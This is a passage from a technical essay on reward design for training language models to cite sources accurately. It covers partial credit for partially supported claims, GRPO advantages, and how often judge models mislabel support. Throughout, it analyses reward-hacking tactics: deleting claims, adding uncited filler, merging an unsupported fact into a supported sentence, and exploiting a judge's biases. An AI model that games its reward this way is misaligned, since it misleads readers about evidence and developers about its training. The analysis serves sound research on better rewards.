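| Average with 1, 0, −1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Advantage with either | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

The same argument works for any three numbers, as long as full support earns more than none. All that matters is how far partial support lies between the other two:

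λ = (partial − none) / (full − none).

Both scales above have a λ of 0.5. A scale of 1, −0.5 and −1 has a λ of 0.25 and would train the policy differently, because it can change which of two answers scores higher. Rejection sampling and preference pairs built from the highest and lowest scores depend only on how the answers rank, so switching between equivalent scales doesn't affect them either.

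The equivalence no longer holds once the reward includes anything else. If DeepRubric's average claim score ran from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the same improvement in support would add twice as much to the total, as if the score's weight had risen from 0.12 to 0.24. The −1 to 1 scale also can't be used for recall, because the F1 formula would divide by zero when recall is −1 and precision is 1.

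A fixed penalty can leave an invalid attempt with a higher reward than a valid answer. *Chaining the Evidence* gives a reward of 0 to any attempt that has a format error or exceeds its limits. With support scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, that is the lowest possible reward. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the bridge answer earns −0.25, so the policy would earn more by breaking the format than by submitting that answer.

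### Adding up claims or averaging them

If the program adds the claim scores instead of averaging them, the choice of which label scores zero can change which answer ranks higher. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for full, partial and no support, the full bridge answer earns 1.5, while its first sentence alone earns 1. With 1, 0 and −1, the full answer earns −1 and the first sentence alone still earns 1. The ranking reverses because the second scale doubles the original total and then subtracts one point for every claim.

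When claim scores are summed, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's expected score is above zero. If full, partial and no support score 1, 0.5 and 0, this is true of any claim with some chance of support, so the reward encourages longer answers. Forty partially supported sentences would score 20, while fifteen fully supported ones would score 15. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the forty sentences would total zero, and another claim would raise the expected reward only if full support were more likely than no support. Huang and colleagues used rewards of +0.2 and −0.2 per sentence, so adding a sentence similarly raises the expected reward only if it is more likely than not to be supported.

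Averaging removes the direct payment for length but creates a reason to delete. If an answer has *n* claims with an average score of *R*, deleting a claim with score *s* changes the average by

(*R* − *s*) / (*n* − 1).

Deleting a claim raises the average whenever that claim scored below it. In the bridge answer, deleting sentence 4 raises recall from 0.375 to 0.5, and deleting sentence 3 as well raises it to 0.75. Sentence 2 scores 0.5, so deleting it next raises recall to 1. Deleting it first would have lowered recall to 0.33, because its score was above the original average. Deleting a partially supported claim therefore raises recall only when the answer's average is above 0.5.

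Fixing a partially supported claim may earn no more than deleting it. Suppose an answer has nine fully supported claims and one partially supported claim. The average score rises to 1 whether the model finds a better source for the tenth claim or deletes it. Deletion is easier, but the reader loses the information in that claim.

The reward also needs a term that makes content worth including, which in DeepRubric is the rubric. Deleting the tenth claim would gain 0.004 through the support term, but the report would lose about 0.071 through the rubric if that claim alone satisfied one of seven equally weighted criteria. The rubric doesn't protect useful details that none of its criteria mention.

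Averaging also rewards adding sentences that score 1 without a citation. Under the rules of LongCite and DeepRubric, opening the bridge answer with "The bridge has had an eventful history" would raise its recall from 0.375 to 0.5, the same gain as deleting the unsupported sentence about lorries.

### Partial support and an uncertain judge

So far each claim has had one definite label, but a language model can also assign a probability to each possible label, and a program can turn these probabilities into a score. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models to write a support label after each sentence that draws on a retrieved passage. A smaller model learned to imitate example labels from GPT-4 and then added labels to the training texts, from which the main model learned to produce text and labels together.

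When the finished model answers a question, it drafts a possible next sentence from each of several retrieved passages. A program ranks these drafts, partly by a support score:

support score = [*p*(full) + 0.5 × *p*(partial)] / [*p*(full) + *p*(partial) + *p*(none)].

This formula is in the paper's appendix, where a misprint labels it as the relevance score. The main text instead describes using only the probability of full support, which gives partial support no credit. The two methods can rank drafts differently. Suppose the model gives one draft a 40% probability of full support and 60% of no support, and another a 30% probability of full support and 70% of partial support. The first draft scores higher under the main text's method, 0.4 to 0.3, but the second scores higher under the appendix formula, 0.65 to 0.4.

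Self-RAG's score is an early use of half credit, but it only helps choose between sentences while the model is answering and isn't a reinforcement learning reward. Asai and colleagues found that giving the score more weight improved citation precision but lowered a measure of fluency. They suggest that longer, more fluent text tends to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support.

A term's influence on the total depends on the range of its scores as well as its weight. In the ranking, support has a weight of 1 and the usefulness of the answer has a weight of 0.5, but each can change the total by up to 1 because support scores run from 0 to 1 and usefulness scores run from −1 to 1.

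A sentence can get a support score of 0.5 because the judge model assigns all its probability to partial support, or because it splits its probability evenly between full support and none. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, although a reader would want to know which it was. They tie only because λ, the credit for partial support, is 0.5. If λ were 0.25, the first case would score 0.25 and the second would still score 0.5.

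Weighting the label scores by their probabilities makes the result less sensitive to small differences in those probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one claim a 51% probability of full support and a 49% probability of partial support, and gives another claim the reverse. Scoring only the most likely label gives the claims 1 and 0.5, while weighting by probability gives them 0.755 and 0.745, which better reflects how similarly the judge rated the claims.

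The same sensitivity can be harmful under GRPO. When every sentence of every answer in a group is fully supported, definite labels give all the answers the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the support term. Probability-weighted scores might be 0.98 for one answer and 0.97 for another, and if nothing else separates the answers, GRPO scales up that difference like any other. The policy would then learn to write sentences that raise the judge's probability of full support, even though the answers were already fully supported.

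## Why partial support earns partial credit, and when it should not

In the bridge answer, source A confirms the length in sentence 2 but not the traffic figure, while the ferry timetable cited in sentence 3 confirms nothing. A reader who checks both citations can verify the length but wastes time on the timetable, so sentence 2 earns half credit rather than none.

This argument assumes that the reader follows the citation. A reader who doesn't follow it won't know that source A covers only the length, so the citation makes the traffic figure look more reliable than it is. For that reader, sentence 2 may be worse than sentence 4, which cites nothing and gives no false assurance. Usefulness to the reader is therefore a reason to give partial support some credit, but not a very strong one, and it doesn't show why the credit should be 0.5. The better argument for half credit is about training.

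### Ranking answers when none has full support

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question, each consisting of one claim, and the judge labels five unsupported and three partially supported. If only full support earns a reward, all eight answers score 0, so their GRPO advantages are also 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If partial support earns 0.5, the mean reward is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the three partially supported answers get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. Training then favours answers that at least draw on the right source, and a small edit might give such an answer full support.

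Coding agents have the same problem, since a whole group of attempts at a difficult task may contain no complete solution. The training recipe in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) therefore rewards each solution by the fraction of checks it passes, so passing 3 out of 12 gives a reward of 0.25.

Partial credit matters less for long answers. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of full support, independently of the others. A group of eight one-claim answers then has no fully supported claim 43% of the time, compared with 0.02% for eight ten-claim answers. Even if partial support earns nothing, the average score over ten claims will usually differ between answers. Equal scores within a group, which give the model nothing to learn from, are a serious problem for short answers and for any reward that requires every claim in a long answer to pass.

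Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of the argument, which they call "more ways to be partly right". A pass-or-fail check can return only two rewards. A rubric with three yes-or-no criteria can return up to eight if the weights differ, and an answer that goes from meeting no criteria to meeting one already earns more. If the judge awards *s* points out of a possible *w* on each criterion, their reward is

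reward = (sum of all *s*) / (sum of all *w*).

They add that averaging reduces noise. If the judge's errors on *M* equally weighted criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the error in the reward has variance τ²/*M*. They acknowledge that averaging doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on every criterion. Noise reduction is a reason to check many claims separately, but not to add a middle label to each one.

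Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on questions drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Only the judge that supplied the rewards had access to the source passage. On new questions, the model's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 41.8%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. These results come from a single training run, and the same judge also scored the rubric test. More importantly, the study did not include a pass-or-fail version for comparison, so the gains can't be attributed to partial credit in particular.

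Other experiments do compare graded and pass-or-fail rewards, with mixed results. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) trained a model to build working applications. An all-or-nothing reward raised its pass rate by only 0.15 percentage points, to 27%, while a graded reward raised it to 33% from the same starting point. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a tool-using model of three billion parameters with either a reward for exactly matching the correct answer or a graded reward for word overlap. The exact-match version averaged 48.0 on five benchmarks, and the word-overlap version averaged 48.2. Graded rewards presumably help most when complete successes are rare at the start of training.

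Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, use the same three numbers as the usual support reward: 0 for a repair that doesn't compile, 0.5 for one that compiles but doesn't match the effect of the correct repair, and 1 for one that does both. They chose the middle score so that attempts could still be ranked early in training, when correct repairs are scarce. Removing it made the agent worse at managing its attempts and deciding when to stop. With the middle score, about 30% of attempts stayed at 0.5. Li and colleagues consider this a useful source of comparisons, but it could also mean that the policy had partly converged on patches that only compile.

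### Stalling on mediocre outputs

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a policy can settle in this way even when the reward ranks every output correctly. They study plain policy gradient, which raises the probability of outputs with above-average rewards but doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation as GRPO does. The policy gives each possible output a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the outputs have nothing in common, training changes an output's score at the rate

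probability of the output × (its reward − expected reward).

An output with a modest advantage can therefore gain faster than the best output if the policy already produces it more often. In one of their simulations, the best output has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.05. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad outputs with a reward of −1 share the remaining probability. The expected reward is 0, so the mediocre output's score rises at a rate of 0.4 and the best output's at 0.05. The best output's probability falls at first because the mediocre one takes so much of the total probability.

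The theorem compares two training runs from the same starting point. One uses the true reward, and the other uses a deliberately wrong reward that scores the mediocre output as low as the bad ones. Let *q* be the initial probability of the best output. As *q* shrinks, the time needed to get close to the best result is at most a constant times 1/*q* with the wrong reward, but at least a constant times 1/*q*^(14/13) with the true reward. The extra time needed with the true reward therefore grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

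"Any amount" refers to the difference between the two times, but the ratio that the theorem guarantees grows slowly. Making the best output a thousand times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio by a factor of only about 1.7, although the actual ratio could be larger.

Shang and colleagues list three simplifications. Each output's score is a linear function of fixed features, there is only one question, and training uses the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates it from samples. The full statement of the theorem also requires more than 88% of the probability to start on the mediocre output, but the simulation suggests that 50% is enough to cause a delay.

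For citations, the most doubtful assumption is that the outputs have nothing in common. Shang and colleagues also analyse what happens without it. If the features of the best and mediocre outputs point in opposite directions, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best output. If the features are similar, the mediocre output need not hinder learning the best one, and if they are very similar, rewarding the mediocre output may even be necessary. A partially supported sentence often differs from a fully supported one by a few words. Sentence 2, for example, would be fully supported without "and carries 20,000 vehicles a day". Learning to write the partial version could therefore make the full version more likely too, which favours half credit. But if the policy tends to add an unsupported detail to every sentence, half credit would reinforce that tendency and could make the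 full version less likely.

They also tested partial credit on a real language model. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts, such as a requirement to start the response with a verb. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using a reward of either 0.5 for each instruction followed, or 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, the half-credit reward could leave it following only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two started at similar rates, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models behaved similarly.

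However, even in the setting where the all-or-nothing reward beat half credit, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of unequal difficulty, the model learned both instructions quickly under half credit and sometimes failed to under the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues chose which pairs to report as representative examples, so the experiment shows that half credit can cause a stall but not how often it does.

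### When GRPO reinforces a partially supported claim

For one-claim answers, a short calculation shows when GRPO encourages partial support. Suppose a group contains *f* answers with full support, *p* with partial support and *u* with none. The mean reward is (*f* + λ*p*) / (*f* + *p* + *u*), and partially supported answers have a positive advantage if λ is above this mean. Multiplying out, the λ*p* terms cancel and the condition becomes

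λ > *f* / (*f* + *u*).

The right-hand side is the fraction of answers labelled full among those labelled either full or none, so the number of partially supported answers doesn't affect it. With λ at 0.5, GRPO reinforces partial support when there are more unsupported answers than fully supported ones, discourages it when there are fewer, and has no effect on it when the two are equal.

The next table gives the advantage of a partially supported answer in three groups of eight.

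| Full, partial, none | Threshold for λ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 5 | 0 | 0 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 0.25 | −0.38 | −0.08 | +0.38 |
| 3, 4, 1 | 0.75 | −0.77 | −0.67 | −0.38 |

In the first row, values of 0.2 and 0.5 have the same effect. When no answer in the group has full support, every reward is either λ or 0, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ from the result. Any positive value therefore has the same effect on training, at least when nothing else enters the reward. Keeping a signal early in training is a reason to give some partial credit, but 0.05 would work as well as 0.5 for this purpose.

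The choice of λ matters once fully supported answers begin to appear. In the second row, half credit gives the one fully supported answer an advantage of +1.89, but the four partially supported answers get +0.38 each, or about 1.5 in total, so much of the update still reinforces partial support. With λ at 0.2, GRPO already discourages partial support slightly.

If we replace the counts in the formula with the policy's probabilities, the condition becomes that partial support earns more than the expected reward. This is also a condition in Shang and colleagues' theorem for the mediocre output to attract probability. In plain policy gradient, a lower λ weakens the attraction, but GRPO cancels this benefit in every group without a fully supported answer.

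GRPO also makes it easier to escape a stall. In a group of seven partially supported answers and one fully supported answer, partial support has a negative advantage for any λ below 1, while the fully supported answer has an advantage of +2.65. The policy must still produce fully supported answers occasionally. If only one answer in a thousand has full support, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain one, and a group made up entirely of partially supported answers provides no training signal.

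In longer answers, the advantage applies to the whole answer rather than to each claim, so a partially supported claim can benefit from well-supported sentences around it, whatever the value of λ.

### An all-or-nothing reward for factuality

The best-known result in favour of strictness comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). Its binary retrieval-augmented reward retrieves passages related to an answer and has a language model check whether they contradict it. The answer earns 1 if the checker finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and a KL penalty, and compared this reward with VeriScore, which splits the answer into claims and gives the share that the evidence supports. The results for the eight-billion-parameter model were as follows.

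| | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors more, with almost no loss of answer quality. In biographies, it cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model trained on VeriScore tended to write more superficially. Chen and colleagues explain that a policy can raise a VeriScore reward by adding true but irrelevant facts or statements too general to be wrong.

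The experiment compared averaging over claims with requiring the whole answer to pass. It didn't test giving 0.5 for partial support, so the result isn't evidence against doing that. VeriScore produces a graded score because it averages over claims, which doesn't require any claim to earn half credit. A citation reward with λ = 0 would be graded in the same sense.

Chen and colleagues tested two other versions of the reward, which help explain the result. In the first, the checker rated answers from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes or no, and the policy exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles of answer. This is the closest comparison of graded and binary scoring, because the checker was the same. The second version converted VeriScore into a binary reward with a cut-off at 0.5. Answer quality still suffered, so a binary reward is not enough by itself. However, that cut-off can pass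 an answer with half of its claims unsupported, so a cut-off at 1 would have matched the all-or-nothing rule better.

The task also differs from citation support. The policy answers from memory, without documents or citations, and the retrieved passages serve only to check its answer. A claim passes this check if the passages don't mention it, whereas a citation judge should mark such a claim as unsupported. "I don't know" also earns the full reward, so the policy can easily avoid an error by not answering.

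A reward that required full support for every claim would be much harder to earn. In the clinical test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 55% of the claims with a genuine quotation were fully supported by it. If each claim independently had that chance of full support, only about 0.3% of ten-claim answers would pass, and nearly every group of answers would score all zeros. An all-or-nothing citation reward might still work for short answers, or late in training when most claims already have full support.

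### Joining a supported fact to an unsupported one

When the program judges whole sentences, half credit also lets a policy raise its average by putting an unsupported fact in the same sentence as a supported one.

Suppose an answer contains one fact that its source supports, one that it doesn't, and *n* other sentences with a mean score of *m*. If the two facts are in separate sentences, they score 1 and 0, and the answer averages

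(*nm* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If they share a sentence, the judge labels it partial and the average is

(*nm* + λ) / (*n* + 1).

Joining the facts gives the higher average when

λ > (*n* + 1 − *nm*) / (*n* + 2).

If the answer has four other sentences, all fully supported, then *n* = 4, *m* = 1 and the threshold is 1/6. With half credit, the answer scores 4.5/5 = 0.90 if the facts share a sentence and 5/6 = 0.83 if they are in separate sentences, even though the content and evidence are the same. Under DeepRubric's formula, which in effect sets λ at two thirds, the joined version would score 0.93.

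When λ is 0.5, the condition simplifies to *m* > 0.5, however many other sentences there are. Joining sentences therefore lowers the score of a poorly supported answer and raises the score of a well-supported one, so the policy gains an incentive to join them as it improves.

The gain is larger if a sentence can earn partial credit for one supported fact and several unsupported ones. Under the TREC definition, the earlier sentence with five facts about the bridge is partially supported even though the source confirms only its length. With four fully supported sentences, it gives an average of 0.90. If the policy wrote the five facts as separate sentences, the average would be 5/9, or 0.56. A judge that overuses the partial label makes this tactic even safer.

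Deleting the unsupported fact would score even higher, so joining it to a supported one helps only when another part of the reward, such as a rubric, gives credit for including it.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest change is to lower λ. In groups of one-claim answers, this does no harm early in training and makes GRPO start to penalize partial support sooner. It does less to prevent joining, because when all *n* other sentences have full support, joining raises the reward whenever λ is above 1/(*n* + 2). A λ of 0.2 is too high with four other sentences, and with 18 the threshold is 0.05. Only λ = 0 removes the incentive in every case, but it also removes the early signal for short answers.

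The closest experiment is in *Chaining the Evidence*, which varied α, the weight that determines how much of a correct answer's reward depends on its evidence. For a four-billion-parameter model, performance improved as α rose from 0, peaked at 0.3 and was lower at 0.5. This suggests that graded evidence scores help when given moderate weight. But 0.3 is not an estimate of the best λ, because α is the weight of the whole evidence score and λ is the value of one label within a score.

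A second remedy is to start with partial credit and then become stricter. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on programming puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with the rate of complete solutions below 0.01%. They then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On a harder family of puzzles, the warm-up never produced a complete solution, so a stricter reward had nothing to reinforce.

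*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this order. Suppose a task requires ten correct decisions. At the very beginning of training, accuracy rises 36 times as fast when the rule rewards any attempt with at least eight correct as when it rewards only attempts with all ten. Later, the lenient rule slows progress because it still rewards attempts that contain mistakes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) raises the standard differently, by adding a new criterion every 100 steps and giving half of the total weight to the newest one.

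For support labels, a schedule might start λ at 0.5 and lower it as full support becomes common. GRPO already has part of this effect with a fixed λ, because partially supported answers lose their advantage once enough others have full support. Whether an explicit schedule would do better is unknown, because the experiment by Sun and colleagues used puzzles with exact tests and no judge.

If the judge checks each fact separately, a supported fact and an unsupported one earn 1 and 0 whether or not they share a sentence, so joining them doesn't change the score. Splitting sentences into single facts also replaces most partial labels with clearer decisions. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared three rewards: a single 0-or-1 outcome, a rating on a scale, and a rubric made up of yes-or-no decisions. The single outcome gave no useful signal for most groups of answers, and the ratings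 were noisy. The rubric gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This favours building a graded score from yes-or-no decisions over asking a judge for a middle value.

But when a score averages over single facts, easy facts can make up for missing or unsupported ones that matter more, as the VeriScore results show. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the same effect with medical rubrics. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of separate criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

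The proposed solution groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only when all of its criteria are met. Grouping the existing criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. The complete method, which also specifies a failure for each group that cancels its reward, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric. Both scores were better than the ordinary sum's, but the first was still well below the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria.

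A citation reward could split a claim into separate facts but group those that a reader needs together. A reader can use a bridge's length without knowing its daily traffic, or the reverse, so those facts can be scored separately. A drug and the week in which to start taking it belong together, so a claim that gets only the drug right should perhaps earn nothing. The partial label would then apply mainly to exaggerations, such as "guarantees" where the source has "up to", and its value could depend on how serious the exaggeration is.

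The last remedy is to give a claim a lower score when the source contradicts it than when the source doesn't mention it. A claim could earn 1 for full support, 0.5 if the source supports part of it and doesn't mention the rest, 0 if the source mentions none of it, and −0.5 if the source contradicts any part. A sentence with two correct facts and a wrong opening year would then earn −0.5, instead of the half credit it earns under the TREC and LongCite rules.

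A source that doesn't mention a claim must still score below one that supports it. Chen and colleagues tried a version of VeriScore that counted every uncontradicted claim as a success, and the policy produced statements that were correct but less relevant. Under such a rule in a citation task, the policy could succeed by citing a ferry timetable for claims about bridge cables, because the timetable would rarely contradict them. Ordinary VeriScore gives an unmentioned claim the same score as a contradicted one, so neither version tests the four-level scale proposed here.

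The effect of that scale would depend on the sources. In the clinical test, the quotations almost never contradicted a claim, so a penalty for contradiction would hardly have affected the scores. The penalty could matter more for a policy that searches the web, where pages disagree with one another and go out of date.

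## How often the judge is wrong, and in which direction

Every reward calculated so far assumes that the judge has chosen the right label. Thakur and colleagues tested this for the TREC 2024 track by comparing GPT-4o's labels with those of human assessors trained for the task by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The assessors made 10,907 judgements, each on one sentence and its first cited passage, for answers from 45 systems on 36 topics. On 22 topics, they did not see GPT-4o's label and chose the same one 56% of the time. On the other 14, they saw the label and could change it, and agreement was 72%.

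| | Full | Partial | None | Mean reward (1, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, from scratch | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 | 0.64 |
| Assessors, editing GPT-4o's labels | 1,812 | 1,076 | 1,277 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 2,045 | 1,330 | 790 | 0.65 |

The 72% agreement is weaker evidence, because a person who has seen a plausible label may accept it. Even so, the assessors lowered 20% of GPT-4o's labels and raised only 8%. The 56% agreement also looks better than it is, because two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree 34% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.33.

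### Turning label errors into reward errors

The next table breaks down the from-scratch judgements. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all pairs, and the last is the average reward that pairs in that row would receive under GPT-4o's labels.

| Assessors' label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
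| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 0.39 |

In five out of six disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors, one chose partial support and the other chose full or none. GPT-4o gave the higher label in 70% of disagreements. When it chose partial support, the assessors agreed a third of the time and chose no support 42% of the time.

A pair that the assessors called unsupported therefore receives an average reward of 0.39 instead of 0. Replacing an unsupported citation with a fully supporting one raises the expected reward by 0.47, less than half the intended increase.

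Lowering λ makes GPT-4o less lenient but hardly more accurate. With λ at 0, an unsupported pair receives an average reward of 0.17, and GPT-4o's mean reward exceeds the assessors' by 0.05 instead of 0.11. But the average size of the error on a pair stays at about 0.26, because each disagreement between partial and full support now produces an error of a whole point.

Agreement statistics can hide this. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for citations in Chinese legal research reports, an expert and the judge agreed more on scores (κ = 0.87) than on labels (κ = 0.82) because some labels share a score. Similarly, setting λ to 0 for the TREC data would give partial and no support the same score of 0, raising agreement on the reward from 56% to 74% with almost no change in the average error.

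### Were the assessors right?

Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed, and asked another person to label them from scratch. On the topics without post-editing, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. On the post-edited topics, the figures were 52% and 37%.

Some of the assessors' mistakes are obvious. One assessor marked a sentence as unsupported when it said that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19, although the cited passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Thakur and colleagues think assessors sometimes missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes credited a passage with facts they knew from elsewhere. GPT-4o's mistakes included confusing police with security specialists, overlooking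 the ends of sentences, and rating passages as partial support when they shared a theme with the sentence but confirmed none of it.

The new labels make GPT-4o look less lenient. The independent person found full support in half of the disputed pairs, while the original assessors had found none in 47% of them. If this person was right, much of the gap between 0.64 and 0.53 comes from the assessors' strictness. But one person made these judgements, and 18% of them on the from-scratch topics matched neither GPT-4o nor the assessors. Even if the person had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, GPT-4o would have been right on roughly 78% of pairs and the assessors on 70%.

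Llama 3.1 405B, given the same prompt, agreed much more with GPT-4o (κ of 0.60) than with the assessors (κ of −0.20). I would put little weight on this, because both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs as partial and may share a tendency to choose that label.

### Judges that reject good citations

A later benchmark suggests the opposite. Leung, Lumer and colleagues took a long report on 25 topics and deliberately corrupted about 60% of its cited claims. For example, they cited a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, although the book defines it as an infinite one. Eight judges then decided whether each of 624 cited pages supported its claim. Six language models proposed the correct answers, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 115 support decisions on which the models disagreed.

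Only about 115 of the 624 citations (18.4%) were good. The judges' F1 scores for identifying them ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and κ ranged from 0.580 to 0.701. The uncertainty ranges for F1 all overlap, so we can't tell from this benchmark which judge is best at checking support. But the judges' errors differed a great deal, as the table shows for three of them. Where necessary, the rates in the table are approximations calculated from other published figures.

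| Judge | F1 | κ | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 32% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.580 | 18% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.590 | 47% | 2% |

The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest corruptions and nearly all of the crudest. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main error was rejecting good citations, and advise developers to reduce the judges' strictness before working on fabrication.

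This holds for every judge when comparing rates, but the counts are less one-sided. GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 21 good citations and accepted about 71 bad ones, because there were far more bad citations than good ones. It was one of three judges that accepted more citations in total than were actually good.

All the claims come from one adversarial document, so the rates may not carry over to the answers that a policy writes in training. Two of the eight judges were also council members. The labels are binary. The prompt asked for 1 or 0, and the analysis counted any score of 0.5 or more as a pass, so the benchmark can't measure how well a judge recognises partial support, the category on which GPT-4o and the TREC assessors disagreed most.

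### Why the direction changes

The same model can err in both directions, so newer models don't seem to explain the contrast. GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected 47% of good citations in the study by Leung and colleagues, was also the automatic judge in the TREC 2025 track, where it was more generous than the assessors. Upadhyay and colleagues published scores from both for 55 submitted systems on 17 topics, and GPT-OSS-120B gave every system a higher weighted recall, usually by 0.05 to 0.2. They did not report how often the labels matched on individual pairs, so the 2025 track has no figure comparable to the 56%.

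The direction of GPT-4o's errors also changes. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled. It accepted only 46% of the supported claims and rejected 92% of the unsupported ones, so it erred on the strict side.

The direction of the judge's errors depends partly on where a scheme puts the line between labels. If only full support counts as a pass in the TREC 2024 data, GPT-4o's errors are fairly even: it rejects 25% of the pairs that the assessors passed and accepts 27% of those they failed. If partial support also counts as a pass, it rejects 7% and accepts 61%. Most of its leniency comes from marking support as partial where the assessors saw none, and a yes-or-no test of whether the facts are supported leaves less room for that.

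Whether the judge passes too many or too few citations also depends on the share that are good. If its error rates stay as in the table, GPT-5.4-mini passes too many when 18% of citations are good and too few when 80% are. In the 80% case, out of every hundred citations, it rejects about 15 good ones and accepts only three bad ones. The two kinds of error cancel out when about 43% are good. As a policy improves during training, the same judge could therefore go from lenient on average to strict.

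But base rates can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B rejected nearly half of the good citations. The source material probably contributed, because TREC gave the judge a passage of at most about 1,000 characters, while Leung and colleagues gave it a web page's content, where supporting evidence is easier to miss. Their prompt also asked about specific facts, numbers and dates.

A judge's instructions can push its errors in one direction. In the clinical test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the judge had to choose the label with less support when it couldn't decide. Two people checked 70 of its labels. One agreed with 91% of them and the other with 89%, and in every disagreement the judge had given the lower label. Agreement was far higher than in TREC, so three-label judging can be less noisy than it was there. The short quotations, the reasoning before each verdict and the majority vote may all have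 helped.

Two judges in RAGTIME, another TREC 2025 track, erred in opposite directions on reports about multilingual news. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) counted a sentence as supported only if each of its citations fully supported it. For one system, an automatic evaluation with Llama 3 70B found 96% of sentences supported, while human assessors found 56%. GPT-5 Mini, which filled in 7,961 missing human labels, was strict enough that the systems' scores were close to what they would have been if all the missing labels had been negative. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs with human labels, its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814.

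A judge's strictness also depends partly on its threshold. Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same scientific answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from 3% to 18%. Yet the three judges that gave continuous scores were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. Developers can correct much of the bias in such a judge by moving its threshold, if they have human labels from the same kind of task to set it with.

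### What lenient and strict errors teach

Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of bad citations and rejects a share *r* of good ones, and its errors are otherwise random. A bad citation then earns *a* on average and a good one earns 1 − *r*, so the expected gain from replacing a bad citation with a good one is

1 − *a* − *r*.

This is 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the reward is an average over cited claims, a judge's leniency or strictness doesn't by itself change which answer GRPO favours in expectation, but it slows learning by shrinking the real difference between answers relative to the noise.

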